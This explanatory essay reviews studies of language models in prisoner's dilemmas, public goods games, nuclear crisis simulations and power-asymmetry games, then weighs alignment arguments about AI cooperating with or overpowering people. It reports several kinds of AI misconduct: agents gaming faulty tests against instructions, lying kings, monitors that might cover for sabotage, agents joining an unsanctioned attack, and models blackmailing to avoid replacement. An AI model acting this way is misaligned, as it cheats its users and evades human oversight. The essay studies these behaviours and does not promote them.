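In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) used these payoffs to test five small models that anyone can download. They called cooperation "blue" and defection "yellow" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. Each model played 100 rounds with a fixed partner, and another 100 in which the researchers told it that its partner would keep changing. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with more than 90 people in each condition.

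| Player | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Falcon also stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions, and Llama, like Phi, cooperated more when its partners changed. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner, which makes sense because they could build trust and retaliate against cheating. Gao and Raffo infer that several of the models have a strong default tendency to cooperate, whatever the circumstances.

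The models may be less cooperative than these results suggest. Blue always meant cooperation and came first in the prompt, so a model that favoured the first option, or the letter B, would look perfectly cooperative. Qwen answered B in all 200 rounds. Swapping the colours would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report doing so, and it lists independent repeat runs as future work. The prompt also told the models to care only about their own total points, so cooperation with a stranger may reflect either a tendency towards kindness or a failure to work out what that instruction implies.

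### Does reasoning make models selfish?

A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each member earns most by free-riding, which means keeping their own money and sharing in what the others gave.

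In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could give tokens to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. If all seven copies share one pot, a copy gets back only about 0.23 of each token it gives. Each copy ends a round with 12 more tokens if they all give everything than if none of them gives anything.

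In every round, the copies also chose between two groups. Members of one group received extra tokens, which they could spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took away three. People had played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices that were free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
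|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that this ability leads models towards strategies that are rational for each player but bad for the group. The prompts gave the models no goal, yet o1-mini explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama more often argued that a large contribution would raise the group's earnings and influence the others.

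The o3-mini results don't fit this explanation well, because the model's average contribution rose as it reasoned more. At high effort it also free-rode more than at the lower settings, so extra reasoning seems to have made its choices more extreme rather than simply more selfish. The high-effort o3-mini result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. All the reasoning models were OpenAI's, and their training probably differed from GPT-4o's in more than the part that taught them to reason.

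Even if reasoning caused the free-riding, the argument for it may have come from human text. Economists have written a great deal about why a self-interested player should contribute nothing, and the models that increasingly defected used this argument much more often than the cooperative ones did. A corpus can therefore contain many examples of people sharing along with a well-known proof that a self-interested player shouldn't. Post-training that rewards correct solutions could easily make a model treat the game as an exam question and give the textbook answer.

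People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o never punished. Human writing contains plenty of retaliation, so the models' preference for rewards more likely comes from post-training. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-trained models are worse than base models at predicting how people treat one another over several rounds.

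### Contracts, mediators and the instruction to win

More recent models almost always defect in games played only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80 per cent of cases.

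GPT-4o's cooperation was not always a sign of goodwill, because in some cases it worked out that defecting was better, then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

The researchers then changed the rules in ways that give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. One change lets players sign a contract, in which they agree in advance to transfer points depending on what each of them does. Without a contract, players in this prisoner's dilemma get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If they agree that anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

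A mediator works without payments. Players can delegate their decision to a program whose rules everyone can see. For example, the program might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Using the mediator is then safe, and refusing it brings no advantage. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them.

| Change to the game | Average score (0 = all defect, 1 = all cooperate) |
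|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with their recent record | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with a fuller record | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

These averages come from mixed populations that included weaker models. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others, the scores for repetition, mediators and contracts rose to 0.99 or higher. Without any of these three mechanisms, the score fell to 0.02 in the same simulation.

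Reputation was much less effective at getting the models to cooperate than repeated rounds with the same partner. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. An earlier experiment cited by Tewolde and colleagues suggests that people, by contrast, may give more when generosity passes from one stranger to another than when two partners give back and forth.

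The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The defection in single games is therefore not evidence of a selfish character. The instruction suited the researchers' aim, which was to find out whether good rules can produce cooperation among selfish players, but it means that the test measures obedience and skill at least as much as values.

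The instruction doesn't explain why newer models defect much more consistently than GPT-4o, which also received it. Models here defected even without reasoning, which earlier studies had blamed for defection. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train nearly all models on worked solutions written by reasoning models, so even a model that answers without reasoning first has learned their conclusions. If so, the defection would come from text written by machines rather than people.

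### Nuclear crises in which nobody gave way

Simulated wars add threats, deception and fear to these choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

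The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a tactical nuclear strike, a limited attack on a military target. Payne describes this as nuclear use, but two of the actions ranked above such a strike are threats to destroy cities. In 76 per cent of games, a leader went at least as far as such a threat. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a random "accident" built into the simulation raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

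No model made a concession in roughly 650 choices, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. After any nuclear action, including warnings, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. For actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 cases out of 28) in another. De-escalating meant only choosing a less violent action than before, so a leader could de-escalate without offering anything.

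The rules and prompts explain much of this. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game, so conceding usually meant losing ground. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would cause allies to defect. In another, they were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". This created a Hobbesian trap, and a model that struck first was acting on what it had been told.

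Payne replies that the historical framing cannot have determined the outcome, because different models behaved very differently in the same crises. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a scenario about alliances, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear warnings. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and escalated to threats against cities. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they would have been as aggressive under neutral rules. Biased rules could make every model more warlike and still leave large differences between them.

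GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it reached the level of a tactical strike 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Payne suggests that post-training on human ratings made it strongly reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. Even then, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war.

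This is a plausible account of the restraint, but something other than the deadline may have overcome it. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, including one about an imminent nuclear attack and one about the destruction of the leader's regime, so the stakes rose along with the time pressure. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two. Separating them would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

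Payne mentions three possible explanations for the models' willingness to use tactical nuclear weapons: the large Cold War literature that treats them as usable, the models' lack of fear, and simple calculation. Only the first would trace the behavior to the training data. That data also contains survivors' accounts of Hiroshima, decades of protest, and a great deal of writing about why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A prompt full of talk about credibility and resolve is much closer to the strategists' writing than to the survivors', so it could lead the models to draw only on the strategists.

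### The same model in a calmer test

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, again including GPT-5.2, to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half the scenarios were about escalation and had five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

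Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against any escalation more often than the other models, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

Part of the contrast with the crisis games comes from counting games instead of decisions. The average game had about 31 decisions, since two leaders each made one per turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be:

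1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

That is still only half of 95 per cent. Because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, differences in training can't explain why it was so much more restrained in the benchmark. The crisis games were scored, grievances built up over many turns, and each side could punish the other's restraint. In the benchmark, the model gave a single piece of advice and always had the option of not escalating.

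Alarming words alone had a smaller effect. In some escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions significantly increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Changing the country made a larger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which the models must have learned about in training. So text about particular countries seems to affect the advice, though the researchers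 can't say whether pretraining or post-training matters more. They also point out that some of the differences may be good strategy, because some countries rely on early nuclear threats.

Cooperation in one area didn't carry over to others. In nearly every answer, the models advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them, but Gemini and the Chinese model GLM rejected cooperation on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections may be due to the models having only two options, cooperating or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" for a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

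The answers matched across all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so a single answer about a nuclear crisis is weak evidence of a model's disposition. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. An earlier war game about a conflict between the United States and China did include national security experts, and models could be more aggressive than the experts.

### An early comparison with a base model

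In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models act for invented nations and scored how much they escalated over time. The study is older but still useful here because it included a base model. The table gives average scores on the fourteenth turn, and higher scores mean more escalation.

| Scenario | GPT-4 before post-training | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
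|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26.5 | 5.8 | 26.0 |
| Invasion | 28.0 | 9.9 | 23.9 |
| Cyberattack | 31.3 | 10.3 | 17.2 |

The base version of GPT-4 ended with an escalation score about three to five times that of the finished version, so post-training seems to have made GPT-4 much more restrained. But post-training did not reliably reduce escalation, because GPT-3.5 had also been through it and escalated almost as much as GPT-4's base version in the neutral scenario.

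The base model started out less aggressive than the finished GPT-4, scoring 6.2 against 8.7 on the first turn of the cyberattack scenario, but the base model's score then rose fivefold. One possible reason is that a few hostile moves make the record look more like the history of a war, which makes war the most likely continuation. If so, the result would show how a base model extends a conflict, and would not mean that human text is mostly about conflict.

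### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy one another's cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for a problem where one of the tests was faulty and correct code would fail it. They could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

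When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among those that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

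Vaid had expected agents to follow the group because models pick up conformity from human text and post-training rewards them for producing what people approve of. On this explanation, agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. Permission could also lead agents to cheat without an example to copy. Among agents working alone who had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who had not read this and whose shared record was still empty.

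But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents also saw in the record a method that worked, when every honest solution they could see had failed. Models readily imitate examples in their prompts, so some of the cheating may be ordinary copying with no social element. In one experiment, seeing honest teammates fail was enough to make 14 per cent of agents cheat, although nobody had shown them how.

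Honesty could spread as well. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that the test was faulty, only 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, a warning was much less effective, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

The agents had the same weights whether they worked alone or in teams, so the immediate cause was what they read during the task. The corpus may still have made them susceptible to what they read. If so, later training can apparently remove much of that susceptibility, since Claude Opus 5.5 resisted completely. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, but cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer's earlier models are therefore a poor guide to how its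 next one will behave in a team.

### Why it is hard to blame or credit the corpus

All of these studies compare different models, or the same model in different situations. When one model behaves differently in two situations, as GPT-5.2 did in the crisis games and the benchmark, the situation must be the cause. Differences between models from different companies probably come largely from post-training, because their training corpora overlap heavily. But companies keep their data secret, so outsiders can't rule out differences in the corpora as a cause.

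Neither comparison can reveal an influence that human text has on every model equally, such as making them all a little more reluctant to concede. No model ever conceded in the crisis games, which could be such an effect. It could just as easily come from the scoring rules, which were also the same for every model.

Comparing a finished model with the base model it was trained from would help. The base model may not follow instructions, so researchers could present the game as a partly finished transcript, but the transcript's style would influence the result. The model might cooperate when the transcript reads like a record of a psychology experiment but choose betrayal when it reads like the opening of a spy novel. Researchers would therefore need to give both models the same varied transcripts. They would also need to test the model after each stage of post-training, because training on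 sample conversations may affect its behavior differently from training with rewards for completed tasks.

Even that would measure only what post-training changes. To measure the corpus's influence, researchers would also have to train base models on different corpora and give each one the same post-training. The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read such results.

| Pretraining text | Base model cooperates | Finished model cooperates |
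|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 50% | 85% |
| Corpus with more accounts of cooperation | 70% | 87% |

Here the additional text raises cooperation by 20 percentage points in the base model, but by only 2 after post-training. People who use the finished model would see almost none of the corpus's effect. If the finished models instead cooperated 75 and 95 per cent of the time, the full 20-point effect would have survived. Tice and colleagues used this design to study text about AI, and much of the difference between their models survived post-training.

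The finished models would also have to play under pressure, because a difference that disappears in a friendly game may return when a model is about to lose. GPT-5.2 seemed almost pacifist until the scenarios changed. Human players should face the same deadlines and scoring rules, since people who could win only by escalating might also concede little.

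## Whether learned cooperation would extend to the people a model deals with

In most of the games that researchers have given to finished models, the players are equals. Each can help or hurt the others, and none can take everything. If human text does make models cooperative in such games, it still matters whether they would cooperate with someone who has little to offer and no way to retaliate, because people may one day be in that position when dealing with much more capable AI systems.

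### Cooperation that depends on need

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that it would not. Dearnaley has made the argument in several essays, including *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, and it has four steps:

1. People cooperate because each side gets something out of it, and they tend to stop when one side no longer does.
2. A model trained on their writing learns to imitate people who cooperate on those terms, and who also want to survive and get ahead.
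3. A far more capable AI could do everything people do for it better by itself.
4. An AI that had learned only this kind of cooperation would then have no reason to go on cooperating with people.

Dearnaley warns against relying on imitation of people, but is not pessimistic about AI in general. Dearnaley argues that the best one can do with any evolved being is form an alliance, but that developers could in principle build an AI that wants nothing for itself.

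The first step is partly right. The Walbiri of Australia, for example, were at peace with neighbours they traded with and married. But being needed has often failed to protect people. Slaveholders depended on the labour of the people they enslaved, and the animals that people need most are the ones they kill in the largest numbers. Foragers were protected from a bully in their own camp because they could band together and kill him. The second step is well supported for base models but less certain for post-trained ones, which predict human retaliation and bargaining less well.

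So the first step should also include the need to avoid retaliation. This strengthens the argument, because a far more capable AI might have no reason to fear people either.

### What people and models do with unequal power

DeLesley Hutchins's essay *Morality as Cooperation Part III* compares a future in which AI no longer needs people to the arrival of European settlers in the Americas. It argues that the settlers had far more power than the indigenous population and little interest in trading with them. This understates the trade, since Europeans traded with indigenous peoples for furs for centuries. But the trade did not stop settlers from taking the land once they wanted it, so the example may be more worrying than the essay suggests.

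Conquests have many causes, including disease, religion and racism, so it is hard to tell how much unequal power contributed. An experiment can isolate it. In 2011 James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker reported one with 280 people in groups of four, which Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, describes. In one version, each group shared a fund of $120, and each member could take up to $30 from it. Whoever took money kept a third of it, and the four members split whatever remained in the fund:

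payoff = amount taken / 3 + amount left in the fund / 4

If nobody takes anything, everyone gets $30. In another version, one member was a "king", who moved last, saw what the others had taken and could take all the rest. If the other three take nothing, a king who empties the fund gets $40 instead of $30, and the others get nothing, losing $90 between them. The players were anonymous and played only once, so nobody could punish him.

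According to Borah, giving one member this power was enough to undermine the cooperation that groups of equals managed. Other members' fear of the king may have contributed, as in a Hobbesian trap, because someone who expects the king to empty the fund has a good reason to take $30 first.

Borah then gave a longer version of the game to 11 language models, with four copies of the same model in each group. After each round, the money left in the fund doubled, up to a limit of $120, so a group could take $60 every round indefinitely. If less than $12 was left, the fund collapsed. The table covers six of the models and gives the share of runs in which the fund lasted all 12 rounds. A "boss" moves last but can take no more than the others. In the last column, the king can lie to the others about how much is in the fund.

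| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is based on only five runs, but the overall pattern is clear. Models that shared well as equals often stopped doing so when one of them had more power.

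It is less clear that the kings were pursuing their own interests. Under a king, the four copies of o4-mini earned a total of about $54 over the game, while the four copies of GPT-4o earned about $953. Even a king who took all of the $54 would have earned much less than one who took a quarter of the $953. The models were able to make this comparison, since in a separate test they all chose the sustainable strategy as the better-paying one at least 92 per cent of the time. Most of these kings were therefore reckless, which is bad for everyone else but isn't what Dearnaley's argument predicts.

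The more restrained kings fit it better. Borah shows runs of GPT-4o and o3 in which the fund survived to the end. In both, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when there was no future fund to protect. This looks like restraint that lasted only as long as it benefited the king, although a model that treated the game as a maths problem would have done the same.

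GPT-4o behaved most like people in the role of king, and smaller models took three to four times as much. A model that imitated people faithfully would therefore have been a better king than most of these models.

Power can also come from knowing when to trust an announcement. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes repeated games in which models first announce what they intend to do. In one, the Diners game, a single Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The paper attributes the gap to Llama taking the others' announcements at face value. Llama did even worse when it saw more announcements before acting. When Claude and GPT agents played together, each earned exactly 2 points.

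The gaps were much smaller in the other games, so this pattern does not hold for strong and weak models in general. But people who take an AI system's stated plans at face value could end up in Llama's position.

### Care for those who cannot repay

People do look after those who can't repay them, which is the most direct reply to Dearnaley. They nurse dying parents, adopt children and send money to strangers after earthquakes. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* finds some hope in the fact that a parent can love a child more than themselves, although its author has no idea how to give a machine that kind of love and suspects it would require a new architecture.

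The dictator game tests a milder form of this generosity. One player divides some money with a recipient who can neither refuse nor retaliate. Someone who cared only about money would keep all of it, but many people give some away. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory in which people have a norm of splitting equally and find it unpleasant to break. In this theory, the discomfort grows the further the split is from equal, and is greater for people who care more about following rules.

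If the theory is right, it weakens the first step of Dearnaley's argument. People write a great deal about fairness, so a model could learn the norm that people should share even with someone they don't need. But norms have limits. The two players in a dictator game could easily have been in each other's place, and few people feel obliged to split their income equally with farm animals, which could not easily have been in theirs.

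Researchers have also played the game with language models. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect what a model decides, so generosity under one wording is weak evidence that the model is reliably generous.

In another experiment, reported in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information that other agents held. An agent neither lost nor gained anything by sending it. Some models reached about 80 per cent of the best possible group performance, while others stayed below 20 per cent, partly because agents withheld information or sent it late. More capable models were not reliably more helpful.

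So some models help without getting anything back, which we wouldn't expect if they had learned only to trade favours. But the researchers had told the agents to maximise the whole group's revenue, so the helpful ones may have just been following instructions. The unhelpful ones had the same instruction and still didn't help, even though they would have lost nothing by doing so.

The written record also contains long arguments on behalf of the powerless. Opponents of slavery published sermons, petitions and newspapers, and people who had escaped it, such as Frederick Douglass, wrote autobiographies. Campaigners against cruelty to animals have urged readers to treat animals well even though the animals could not reward them for it. These texts are more relevant here than most writing about cooperation because in them people urge the stronger side to restrain itself when nobody can force it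 to.

But these arguments exist because so many people needed persuading. Slavery lasted for thousands of years before the movements against it succeeded, and slaveholders also wrote in defence of it. The corpus therefore shows that powerful people can be moved by such arguments but can also ignore them for a very long time.

Animals are the harder case, since most people eat them. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tests models on 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals, over half of them about animals raised for meat. It measures separately whether a model recognises the discrimination and whether it calls the statement morally wrong. This is useful because a model could easily learn from human text both to recognise the prejudice and to share it.

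Developers can add text to the corpus that shows the strong protecting the weak, and they can reward the same behaviour in post-training. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that this could work, since models trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI still behaved better after post-training. Dearnaley welcomed the result in *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, which describes post-training as about four times as effective when it starts from the better base model.

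That reading overstates what post-training contributed. The finished models chose misaligned answers about a quarter as often with the extra documents as without them, but the base models already chose them only a fifth as often. The documents gave post-training a better starting point but don't seem to have made it more effective. The result is still encouraging, although none of these models had any real power over anyone.

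### Institutions instead of inherited values

Some writers would rather not depend on an AI's values. People who dislike one another still trade and obey the law, because courts, contracts and elections make it worthwhile. In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, Hutchins (2024) argues that when cooperation brings tangible benefits, a group of intelligent agents will have to work out rules for it. If so, even an AI trained on no human data could develop something like morality.

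Hutchins acknowledges that this argument has limits. Three to five people can bring down the strongest individual, so a person can gain power only through other people. A nation, however, can grow stronger by conquering another, and an AI might grow stronger by seizing computers. A nation that can support itself also has less reason to cooperate. Hutchins expects AI to go on cooperating with people while they provide something of economic value, such as maintaining data centres, and thinks the danger will rise sharply if people's share of the economy becomes too small.

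The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes a more detailed case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Goldstein's "cultural approach" to alignment is to design institutions that give AI systems a reason to cooperate whatever their goals are. It starts from a standard model of war, in which two sides want the same resources and fighting would destroy some of them. If the AI side would win with probability *p*, and war would destroy a share *d* of the resources, then:

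value of war to the AI side = *p*(1 − *d*)

value of war to people = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The two values add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole, so there is always a way to divide the resources that both sides prefer to war. But the model promises only peace, and the terms can be terrible:

| AI side's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Share people could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|
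| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9–19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1–2% |

Goldstein thinks even such deals could easily fail. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources and each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each will then demand at least 56 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. Such disagreements about the odds are likely because nobody has fought a war of this kind and AI abilities are hard to measure.

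A deal also needs trust. If people expect AI systems to be much stronger next year, they have little reason to believe the systems will keep to this year's terms. And wars between people often stay limited because each side has civilians, cities or other things it wants spared. An AI side might have none of these, so the two sides would find it harder to agree on what not to attack.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain from trade. Allowing them to take part in democratic institutions might also help. Dearnaley considers AI rights extremely dangerous, because they could give a badly aligned system power it couldn't have taken on its own. They disagree mainly about whether developers can build AI that wants nothing for itself. Such an AI would have no use for rights, but one with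 its own goals and no legal way to pursue them would have more reason to use force.

The institutional approach has much the same weakness as inherited cooperation. Goldstein analyzes AI systems roughly as powerful as people, and accepts that models of strategic conflict don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. Contracts made models cooperate in experiments partly because the experimenters enforced them. If one side became so strong that nobody could enforce a contract against it, people would again depend on its values. Institutions may therefore be most useful before then, by slowing the growth of the gap in power or keeping any one system from getting too far ahead.

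### When AI systems cooperate with one another

*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* is much more optimistic. It argues that complex systems tend towards cooperation, and that an AI descended from language models would keep the deep structure of human values. The main risk it identifies is that people will use less advanced AI to concentrate power in the meantime. But even if complex systems do tend towards cooperation, an advanced AI might cooperate with other AI systems and leave people out.

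The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects who do best as a pair if neither confesses. If they cooperate with each other, the police may have to let two criminals go. Companies that agree to keep prices high are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. A cooperation score in a game measures only how well the players treat each other.

This matters for safety because developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. Suppose three systems monitor a fourth, and each misses 10 per cent of the fourth system's attempts at sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of attempts will get past all three. If they cover for the fourth system, every attempt could go unreported. People are safer in this case if the monitors are willing to report other AI systems.

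Such cooperation has already caused harm. The research institute METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined in an unsanctioned attack on another company.

Hutchins expects AI systems to have more reason to work with one another than with people. They can communicate much faster, and they don't share human concerns such as food, romance and children. The result could resemble parochial altruism, with people as the outsiders.

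That division isn't inevitable. AI systems work for rival companies and on conflicting tasks, and the Claude agents in the Diners game showed no loyalty to Llama. In Vaid's experiments, honest warnings from one agent stopped many others from cheating. Goldstein suggests keeping AI systems different from one another to make it harder for them to act together, although that would also hinder their cooperation on useful work.

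### Would a more capable AI need people?

The third step of Dearnaley's argument is not true of present systems, which rely on people to make their chips, generate their electricity and repair their data centres. Greater ability may not make it true either, because someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person can do one unit or one repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does. If it instead gives a person something worth 5 units of research to do the repair, both are better off.

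This stops working if the AI can cheaply run another copy of itself and give the copy a robot to do repairs. The person then has to compete with the copy, and needs food, housing and land that the AI might use for something else. So the third step depends on how the cost of running and equipping AI systems compares with the cost of keeping people alive, which we can't determine from the historical record.

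The fourth step assumes that the AI would have interests of its own. Dearnaley compares a base model to a stage on which many characters appear, each with a wish to survive that the stage itself doesn't have. Post-training could turn one of those characters into a lasting agent that still wants to survive. This is a real possibility, since some models have resorted to blackmail in tests where they faced replacement. However, later training greatly reduced the behaviour in those tests.

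An AI with no interest in survival or power could help people without needing them. If it did want to survive and gain power, the cooperative habits it learned from text would be least reliable once no one could stop it from taking what it wanted. Experiments with small sums of money and simulated kings can show how models handle a little power over others, but they can't show what a model would do with that much power.
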